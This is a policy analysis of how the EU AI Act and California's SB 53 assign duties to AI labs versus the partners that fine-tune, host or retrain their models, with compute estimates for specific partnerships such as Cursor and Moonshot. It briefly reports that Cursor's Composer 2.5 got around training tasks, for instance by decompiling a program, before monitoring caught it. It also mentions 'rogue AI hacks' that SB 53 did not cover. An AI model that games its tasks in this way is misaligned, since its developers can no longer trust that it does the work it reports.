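Fully testing every modified model would take time, so the framework also uses signs of change that are quicker to check, including the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights changed. The EU's one-third test uses only compute.

Pacchiardi and colleagues find that no general rule can link these signs to behaviour, because methods differ in efficiency. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and costs less. Two partners could use the same compute and change their models by very different amounts. For quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, the authors consider compute irrelevant. They propose studying one common method at a time:

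1. Choose measures that describe the alteration.
2. Design experiments that vary these measures systematically.
3. Run the experiments on a set of models.
4. Compare each model's capability profile before and after.
5. If the measures predict the change well enough, use them to set a threshold.

In the framework's example, researchers would store the weights of the older models GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits each and test how far the profiles shift. This test is only proposed, and the framework reports no trial on any model. It also doesn't estimate the money or working hours required. It predicts that the assessment will be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find reliable signs, and it leaves all thresholds to policymakers.

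A partner could still use the approach now. If it crosses the one-third threshold but believes the model has changed little, it could support that claim with profiles of both versions. If it stays far below the threshold but trains on sensitive material, a targeted comparison could reveal a significant change before the AI Office finds it.

Behavioural tests cannot fully replace compute because their results come too late for some duties, such as notifying the Commission, which a provider may have to do before training begins. A sensible rule would use compute to require early notice and behaviour to decide which duties apply, as Heim and Koessler's argument suggests. It would also need to cover small modifications that partners make in dangerous fields, since a compute filter would never select these for testing.

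### Binding the partner or the lab

If compute identifies the wrong partners, legislators could lower the threshold for partners or put more duties on labs. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous modifications, but also many harmless ones, because companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes such as customer service. Many of these companies have no staff who can test for systemic risks.

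There are fewer labs than partners, and labs know their models better. A lab could test how its model responds to typical fine-tuning, limit what partners may change, or offer fine-tuning only on its own machines. The last option protects the most, but it gives the lab access to the partner's data and power over the partner's product, which a bank or hospital may not accept.

Testing in advance has limits once a lab hands over a model's weights. EU law lets the maker of a high-risk system plan for later changes in its original assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether a model provider could do the same, which would require calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

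This supports making labs responsible only for the foreseeable effects of fine-tuning. Requiring only partners that hold the weights and train on sensitive subjects to test for dangerous changes would cover the unforeseeable effects, and would burden those partners less than a provider's full duties. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 contains this requirement.

### More training after the main run

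Labs first train a model on a very large body of text and then refine it, increasingly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly the same time as reasoning models spread and labs focused more on reinforcement learning.

This trend could bring more partners over the EU's one-third line, because partners can do the later stage themselves. Suppose a lab uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If a partner receives the finished model, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, one-third of the 6 × 10^25 total. If it receives the model before reinforcement learning, the threshold falls to about 1.3 × 10^25. A partner that then does as much reinforcement learning as the lab did adds 50% to the original compute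 and becomes the provider.

For partners that start from finished models, the effect is less clear. The Commission compares the partner's training compute with the lab's total, which includes the lab's own reinforcement learning, so the threshold rises as the lab does more training. A partner becomes more likely to cross it only if its own training compute grows faster than the lab's. Outsiders can seldom check this because labs usually keep their training compute secret.

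Reinforcement learning can require many attempts for each useful thing a model learns. For systemic-risk models, the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data counts, so a partner that records only the compute for the final weight updates could seriously underestimate its share.

### Anthropic's disclosure and SB 53

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes the training after the main run.

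A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it gives such a model to a partner, or report critical safety incidents involving the model. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer, and the whistleblower rules also cover the smaller models it deploys.

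The same model can still be in the EU's highest tier. A partner that sells the model in both the EU and California would benefit from the lab's EU documentation, but SB 53 would not entitle the partner to any information about the model.

McCandlish also argues that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack and that Senator Wiener considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A lower compute threshold might not be enough to cover the break-in, which would also have to meet the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

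The disclosure means that the inherited-compute reading covers fewer partners in practice. If the lab used 6 × 10^25 operations and the partner adds 10^24, the total is only 6.1 × 10^25, so that model does not make either company a frontier developer.

The disclosure helps less with the EU's one-third test. A partner needs a lower limit on the compute the lab used, and Anthropic has given only an upper limit that applies to most of its models. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A partner that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP before exceeding one-third. If the partner cannot know or estimate the original compute, the fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, which is 3.7% of the original compute.

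Outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that the Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov thought that several of them had probably taken fewer than 10^26. If so, a partner relying on the earlier guess would have set its limit at 10^26, more than three times too high. Nesov now suspects that the guess was based on the wrong numerical precision, which affects how many operations a chip can perform per second.

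### A lower threshold

Two opposite trends make any fixed compute threshold unreliable. As companies use more compute, more models exceed the threshold, and Epoch AI warns that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising it. More efficient training, meanwhile, lets highly capable models stay below the threshold. The EU's one-third test avoids the first problem by comparing the partner's compute with the lab's. But if a lab learns to train an equally capable model with half the compute, the limit for partners who modify that model also falls by half.

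Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. A lower threshold would also make the dispute over inherited compute more important. The following table shows which companies a given model would make frontier developers if California changed only the number in its definitions.

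| Original model | Partner adds | At the current 10^26 | At 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 10^24 | Neither | The lab; also the partner if it inherits the lab's compute |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Neither | Both, on either reading |
| 9.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | The partner, but only if it inherits the lab's compute | The lab; also the partner if it inherits the lab's compute |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Neither | The partner, but only if it inherits the lab's compute |

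At the lower threshold, a partner would need about 7,800 H100s for a month to qualify through its own training, compared with 78,000 today. Many large companies could obtain that much compute. If the inherited-compute reading prevailed, a large bank would also qualify by spending a few hours fine-tuning a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A revenue test would exempt start-ups but not the bank. If California lowers the threshold, it should therefore also specify whose compute counts.

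A state report of November 2026 goes beyond compute. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Read literally, "all AI companies" includes a partner that fine-tunes a model lightly or only builds a product on it. The recommendations are not yet law, and a bill would have to define which companies it covers. If the bill defined them by compute alone, it would again miss small modifications that make a model more dangerous.

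## How do the rules apply to actual partnerships?

In most of the large AI partnerships, the lab probably still has the duties under both laws, even when the partner runs the model or sells it under its own name. The clearest exception is Cursor, which makes AI coding software. It built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and says it did most of the training itself. Cursor is very likely the EU provider of the Composer models. These models probably belong to the EU's highest tier, but SB 53 probably doesn't cover them. Apple's deal with Google is the hardest to classify, because the companies' joint statement doesn't make clear who trains Apple's new models.

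The contracts behind these deals are mostly confidential, so each answer relies on the companies' announcements and reasonable inferences from them.

The European Commission's list of companies that have signed the code of practice gives a first indication of which companies expect to be providers, though it doesn't show which models each company considers its own. In September 2026, the list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Apple, Moonshot and Cursor were not on the list.

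### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and builds them into its own products, such as Copilot. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to the models' weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. Microsoft probably has working copies of the models it serves, but its rights to the weights don't prove that it holds every model. OpenAI trains the models. Microsoft sells them under OpenAI's name on Azure but puts its own name on Copilot. The two companies' announcements don't include a figure for training compute. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI has published a framework that responds to SB 53.

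In the EU, OpenAI is likely the provider, because it developed the models and supplied them first. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement in April 2026. According to Microsoft, its licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's products will normally appear on Azure before other clouds. Launching on Azure first can affect when OpenAI places a model on the Union market, but it doesn't make Microsoft the provider.

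Heavy retraining by Microsoft could change who is responsible. If OpenAI had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, Microsoft could add up to 10^26 FLOP before it exceeded a third of that. If Microsoft could neither learn nor estimate OpenAI's figure, its limit would be only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft would struggle to argue that it couldn't find out, because it has rights to the weights and a large shareholding in OpenAI.

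OpenAI is probably also the frontier developer under California's law, as its decision to publish a framework for SB 53 suggests. It is less clear when its transparency reports are due. The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 at the latest, including models meant only for research or internal use. If OpenAI let Microsoft use a new frontier model of this kind in its business, a report would be due even if no customer had access to it. The announcement of those terms doesn't establish whether Microsoft has received any such model.

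Microsoft may also be a frontier developer because of its own models. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a Chinese business news report, mentions seven models that Microsoft released in June 2026 for tasks such as image editing, speech and coding, but gives no compute figures. If Microsoft used more than 10^26 operations on any one of its models, SB 53's unclear wording could require it to publish reports on the OpenAI models it hosts too.

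Microsoft's investment matters less. By June 2026 it had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to 陆. Neither sum shows that Microsoft controls OpenAI, and OpenAI would exceed SB 53's revenue threshold even without Microsoft's revenue.

### Amazon and OpenAI

Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI covers a finished product as well as computing power. According to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), the two companies announced in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would be the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier. Businesses use this platform to build, run and manage teams of AI agents.

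OpenAI trains the models, and its name stays on the platform. AWS's computers probably store at least some of the models' weights, but the report doesn't establish who controls those weights. It also doesn't give the amount of compute used for training. Both companies have signed the code.

OpenAI is the likely EU provider of both the models and the platform. Amazon may be a distributor of the platform.

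OpenAI is also the likely frontier developer under SB 53. Whether Amazon may run the models for its own purposes is unknown, and the answer affects when OpenAI's transparency reports are due.

OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Supplying chips does not make Amazon a developer of OpenAI's models, even if OpenAI trains the models on those chips.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. According to 陆, it promised in April 2026 to spend at least $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, added $5 billion that month and may add up to $20 billion more. Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. These sums do not by themselves make either lab Amazon's affiliate.

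If OpenAI fine-tuned one of its existing models for Amazon and kept the weights, OpenAI would probably remain the provider under the EU AI Act. Amazon could become the provider if it ordered a new model and sold it in the EU under its own name.

### Apple and Google

Apple and Google said in a joint statement in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple's AI features, will be "based on" Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). They added that these features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system. AppleInsider reports that Google's technology will operate under Apple's rules.

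Apple will presumably hold the weights of at least the models on its devices. The statement doesn't establish who trains them, and the companies gave no compute figures. The products carry Apple's names, including Siri. Google has signed the code and published a frontier framework, while Apple is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

The words "based on" could describe several technical arrangements, and which company counts as the provider depends on the arrangement they chose. The table assumes that Google used more than 10^26 operations to train the Gemini model in question, which Google has not confirmed.

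| What the companies may be doing | Likely EU provider | Likely frontier developer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Apple runs a Gemini model unchanged or after light fine-tuning | Google | Google; also Apple if it fine-tunes the model and inherits Google's compute |
| Apple retrains a Gemini model with more than a third of the original compute | Apple, for the new version | Google; also Apple if its own compute exceeds 10^26 or it inherits Google's |
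| Apple trains smaller models on Gemini's outputs | Apple, if the models are general-purpose | Google, for Gemini only |
| Google trains a new model to Apple's order | Apple | Google, if the new model exceeds 10^26; arguably also Apple |

More than one row may apply. A phone can run only a fairly small model, so Apple may distil one from Gemini for its devices and use a larger model, closer to the original, on its servers. Apple would then be the provider of the small model and Google the provider of the large one. The small model could easily be general-purpose under the Act, since a model with 3 billion weights would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens.

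The arrangement is hardest to classify if Google adapts an existing Gemini model to Apple's specification. Apple could argue that Google was only changing its own model, while Google could argue that Apple had the model developed. If the training started from Gemini's weights and used little additional compute, it is more natural to hold Google responsible.

Google and Apple are both based in California, so Google may hand over the model in the United States. Google would gain little from excluding the EU market in its contract with Apple, because it already sells the model in Europe.

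Apple's privacy arrangements could make Google's duties harder to perform. Suppose Google is the provider of a systemic-risk model on Apple's servers, and criminals use it to attack a hospital. Google must track and report serious incidents, but it might not see what Apple's customers ask the model. Google would therefore need a contract requiring Apple to notify it quickly of such incidents. A right to read customers' requests would conflict with the privacy Apple has promised them.

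### Cursor and Moonshot

Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Users found references to Moonshot's Kimi, and Cursor confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have named Kimi from the start, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

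Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, so anyone can have a copy. Moonshot said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks, which hosts models and provides reinforcement learning (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fireworks may therefore have stored the weights on its platform, but Cursor was in charge of changing them.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor trained the model it sells as Composer. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks and updated all the weights.

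Cursor has been unusually open about its share of the compute. According to eWeek, its vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model. The Decoder applies that figure only to pretraining, in which case reinforcement learning would add to Cursor's share. On its *Composer* product page, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, to its own training.

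These are shares rather than numbers of operations, but Moonshot has published enough to estimate the rest. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the model uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens and then used about 15.7 trillion more to make K2.5. The formula in the Guidelines gives:

6 × 32 billion × 30.7 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

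The calculation uses only the active weights because the model does not use the others to process a given token. Using all 1.04 trillion weights would give about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly put the model above every threshold in either law. The active-weight estimate omits Moonshot's reinforcement learning, so the true figure is higher.

Combining this estimate with Cursor's statements gives approximate figures for both Composer models.

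| Model | Share from Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's own compute | Cursor's compute compared with the original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 300% | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | about 570% | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

On these figures, Cursor is the EU provider of both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 if it offers them to customers in the Union. The EU threshold is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Because Kimi K2.5 appears to be below the highest tier, only the compute Cursor used to update the weights counts toward the threshold, not the compute it used for other work such as generating private training tasks. Even so, Cursor would stay below the threshold only if weight updates took less than about 11% of its own compute for Composer 2, or 6% for Composer 2.5.

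The totals also exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that both are systemic-risk models, and Cursor would have the additional duties in Article 55.

Cursor has two possible defences:

- **Composer is not a general-purpose model.** Cursor's researchers describe Composer 2 as specialised for software engineering. But it also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web, and Cursor advertises its successor for planning and design as well as programming. This defence is weak.
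- **Composer does not belong in the highest tier.** Cursor could show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, particularly outside programming. Its own advertising would count against it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Cursor reports 69.3% for Composer 2.5, 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The defence has become stronger since then because the leading labs have released better models.

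Cursor's technical report explains the methods in detail but does not replace the documentation and public training summary that a provider must prepare. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor also left Kimi out of its announcement, but the EU's documentation form would have required Cursor to name it.

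Keeping the documents current could take a lot of work, because Cursor says it learns from customers' use of Composer and releases improved versions several times a day. If Cursor is the provider, these versions all count as one model, but it must still assess whether the changes add up to a new risk. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, gives a reason to assess them carefully. It reports that during training the model got around tasks instead of solving them as intended, including by decompiling a program to reconstruct a missing part. Cursor says it caught these cases with monitoring tools.

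SB 53 probably doesn't apply to either Composer model, because the estimated totals are well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, whether or not a company inherits the original developer's compute. It's unclear how Cursor measured its 85%. If it counted hours of chip time instead of operations, the total could be higher, since Cursor used NVIDIA's recent B300 chips for Composer 2 and faster chips do more operations in an hour. The total for Composer 2.5 would have to be about 2.5 times the estimate to reach the threshold.

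### SpaceXAI and Cursor

Cursor then became part of a group that trains much larger models. It announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in April 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). It came out in July, when the two companies were still separate.

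SpaceXAI presumably holds Grok 4.5's weights, and the model carries its Grok name. The companies have not made clear how they divided the training. On its product page for Composer 2.5, Cursor said that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute, but it did not identify this model as Grok 4.5. Ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 would be 3.9 × 10^26 operations, above all the compute thresholds in both laws. SpaceXAI has signed the safety chapter of the code, under its earlier name, and published a frontier framework.

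SpaceXAI is the likely provider of Grok 4.5 under the EU AI Act, because it helped develop the model and released it under its own name. Cursor probably worked on the model on SpaceXAI's behalf. California's rule is harder to apply to joint training. The larger model was to run on Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's computing centre, which suggests that SpaceXAI is the frontier developer. But Cursor may be one too if its staff planned and ran a large part of the training. Training logs and the partnership contract would help settle the question.

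SpaceX's purchase of Cursor doesn't settle whether Cursor is a frontier developer, since a company doesn't become one through its affiliates. The purchase does affect the revenue test for large frontier developers. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the purchase and the end of September. If Cursor is a frontier developer in 2027, its own 2026 revenue will be enough to make it a large one, without counting the rest of SpaceX's.

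The group renamed Cursor's product Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The new name doesn't change who trained the models in the product. Customers can still choose other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Google's, according to 凤凰网. The product therefore contains models from different providers: SpaceXAI for Grok, probably Cursor for Composer, and Anthropic or Google for theirs. SpaceXAI's signature on the safety chapter doesn't clearly cover Composer, because Cursor was a separate company when it developed Composer's first versions.

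### What partners publish about the models they use

Two companies that host Kimi K2.5 leave most of the documentation to others. NVIDIA states on its page, *Kimi-K2.5*, that it neither owns nor developed the model, and directs readers to a description from outside the company. Microsoft describes the architecture on its catalogue page, *FW Kimi K2.5*, but notes that "the provider" has not supplied the technical specifications, training time or training cut-off date.

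Microsoft doesn't identify the provider in that notice. "FW" probably stands for Fireworks, so "provider" may mean Fireworks, as the supplier of the hosted version, rather than Moonshot. In the EU, the name in a catalogue wouldn't determine who the provider is, and Moonshot would probably still be the provider of the unchanged model.

This practice is consistent with the EU rules on hosting, but it is weak evidence of what the law requires, because hosts would have the same commercial reasons to disclaim responsibility under different rules. It can also leave customers without answers. For example, a company that builds on Kimi through Microsoft may have to ask Moonshot for the training cut-off date, and Moonshot hasn't signed the code and so hasn't promised to answer within 14 days.

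Cursor did more than the hosts by publishing its training methods and test results and by naming Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5. Its publications are most useful to engineers and customers, who can learn how the model works and how well it performs. A copyright holder would learn little from them about whether Cursor used a particular collection of code.

The table gives the likely answer for each partnership. The California column assumes that each lab used more than 10^26 operations on the relevant model, except for Composer, where the estimate is lower.

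| Partnership | Likely EU provider | Likely frontier developer in California | Fact that could change the answer | Published practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and OpenAI:** Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether Microsoft retrains a model heavily, or used more than 10^26 operations on one of its own | Both have signed the code; OpenAI has a framework for SB 53 |
| **Amazon and OpenAI:** Amazon distributes OpenAI's agent platform | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether Amazon orders a model of its own; in California, Amazon's access to the models affects when a report is due | Both have signed the code |
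| **Apple and Google:** Apple builds its models on Gemini | Google for a lightly changed Gemini model; Apple for a new model it trains or orders | Google | Who trains Apple's models, and whether they start from Gemini's weights | Google has signed the code and has a framework; Apple is not on the list of signatories |
| **Cursor and Moonshot:** Cursor retrains Kimi K2.5 and sells it as Composer | Cursor for Composer; Moonshot for Kimi K2.5 | Probably neither, on the basis of these models | The actual number of operations behind Cursor's 85% | Cursor has published a technical report but not the details of its training data; neither is on the list of signatories |
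| **SpaceXAI and Cursor:** the companies train Grok 4.5 together | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, possibly also Cursor | How the companies divided the training and the computing power | SpaceXAI has signed one chapter of the code and has a framework |
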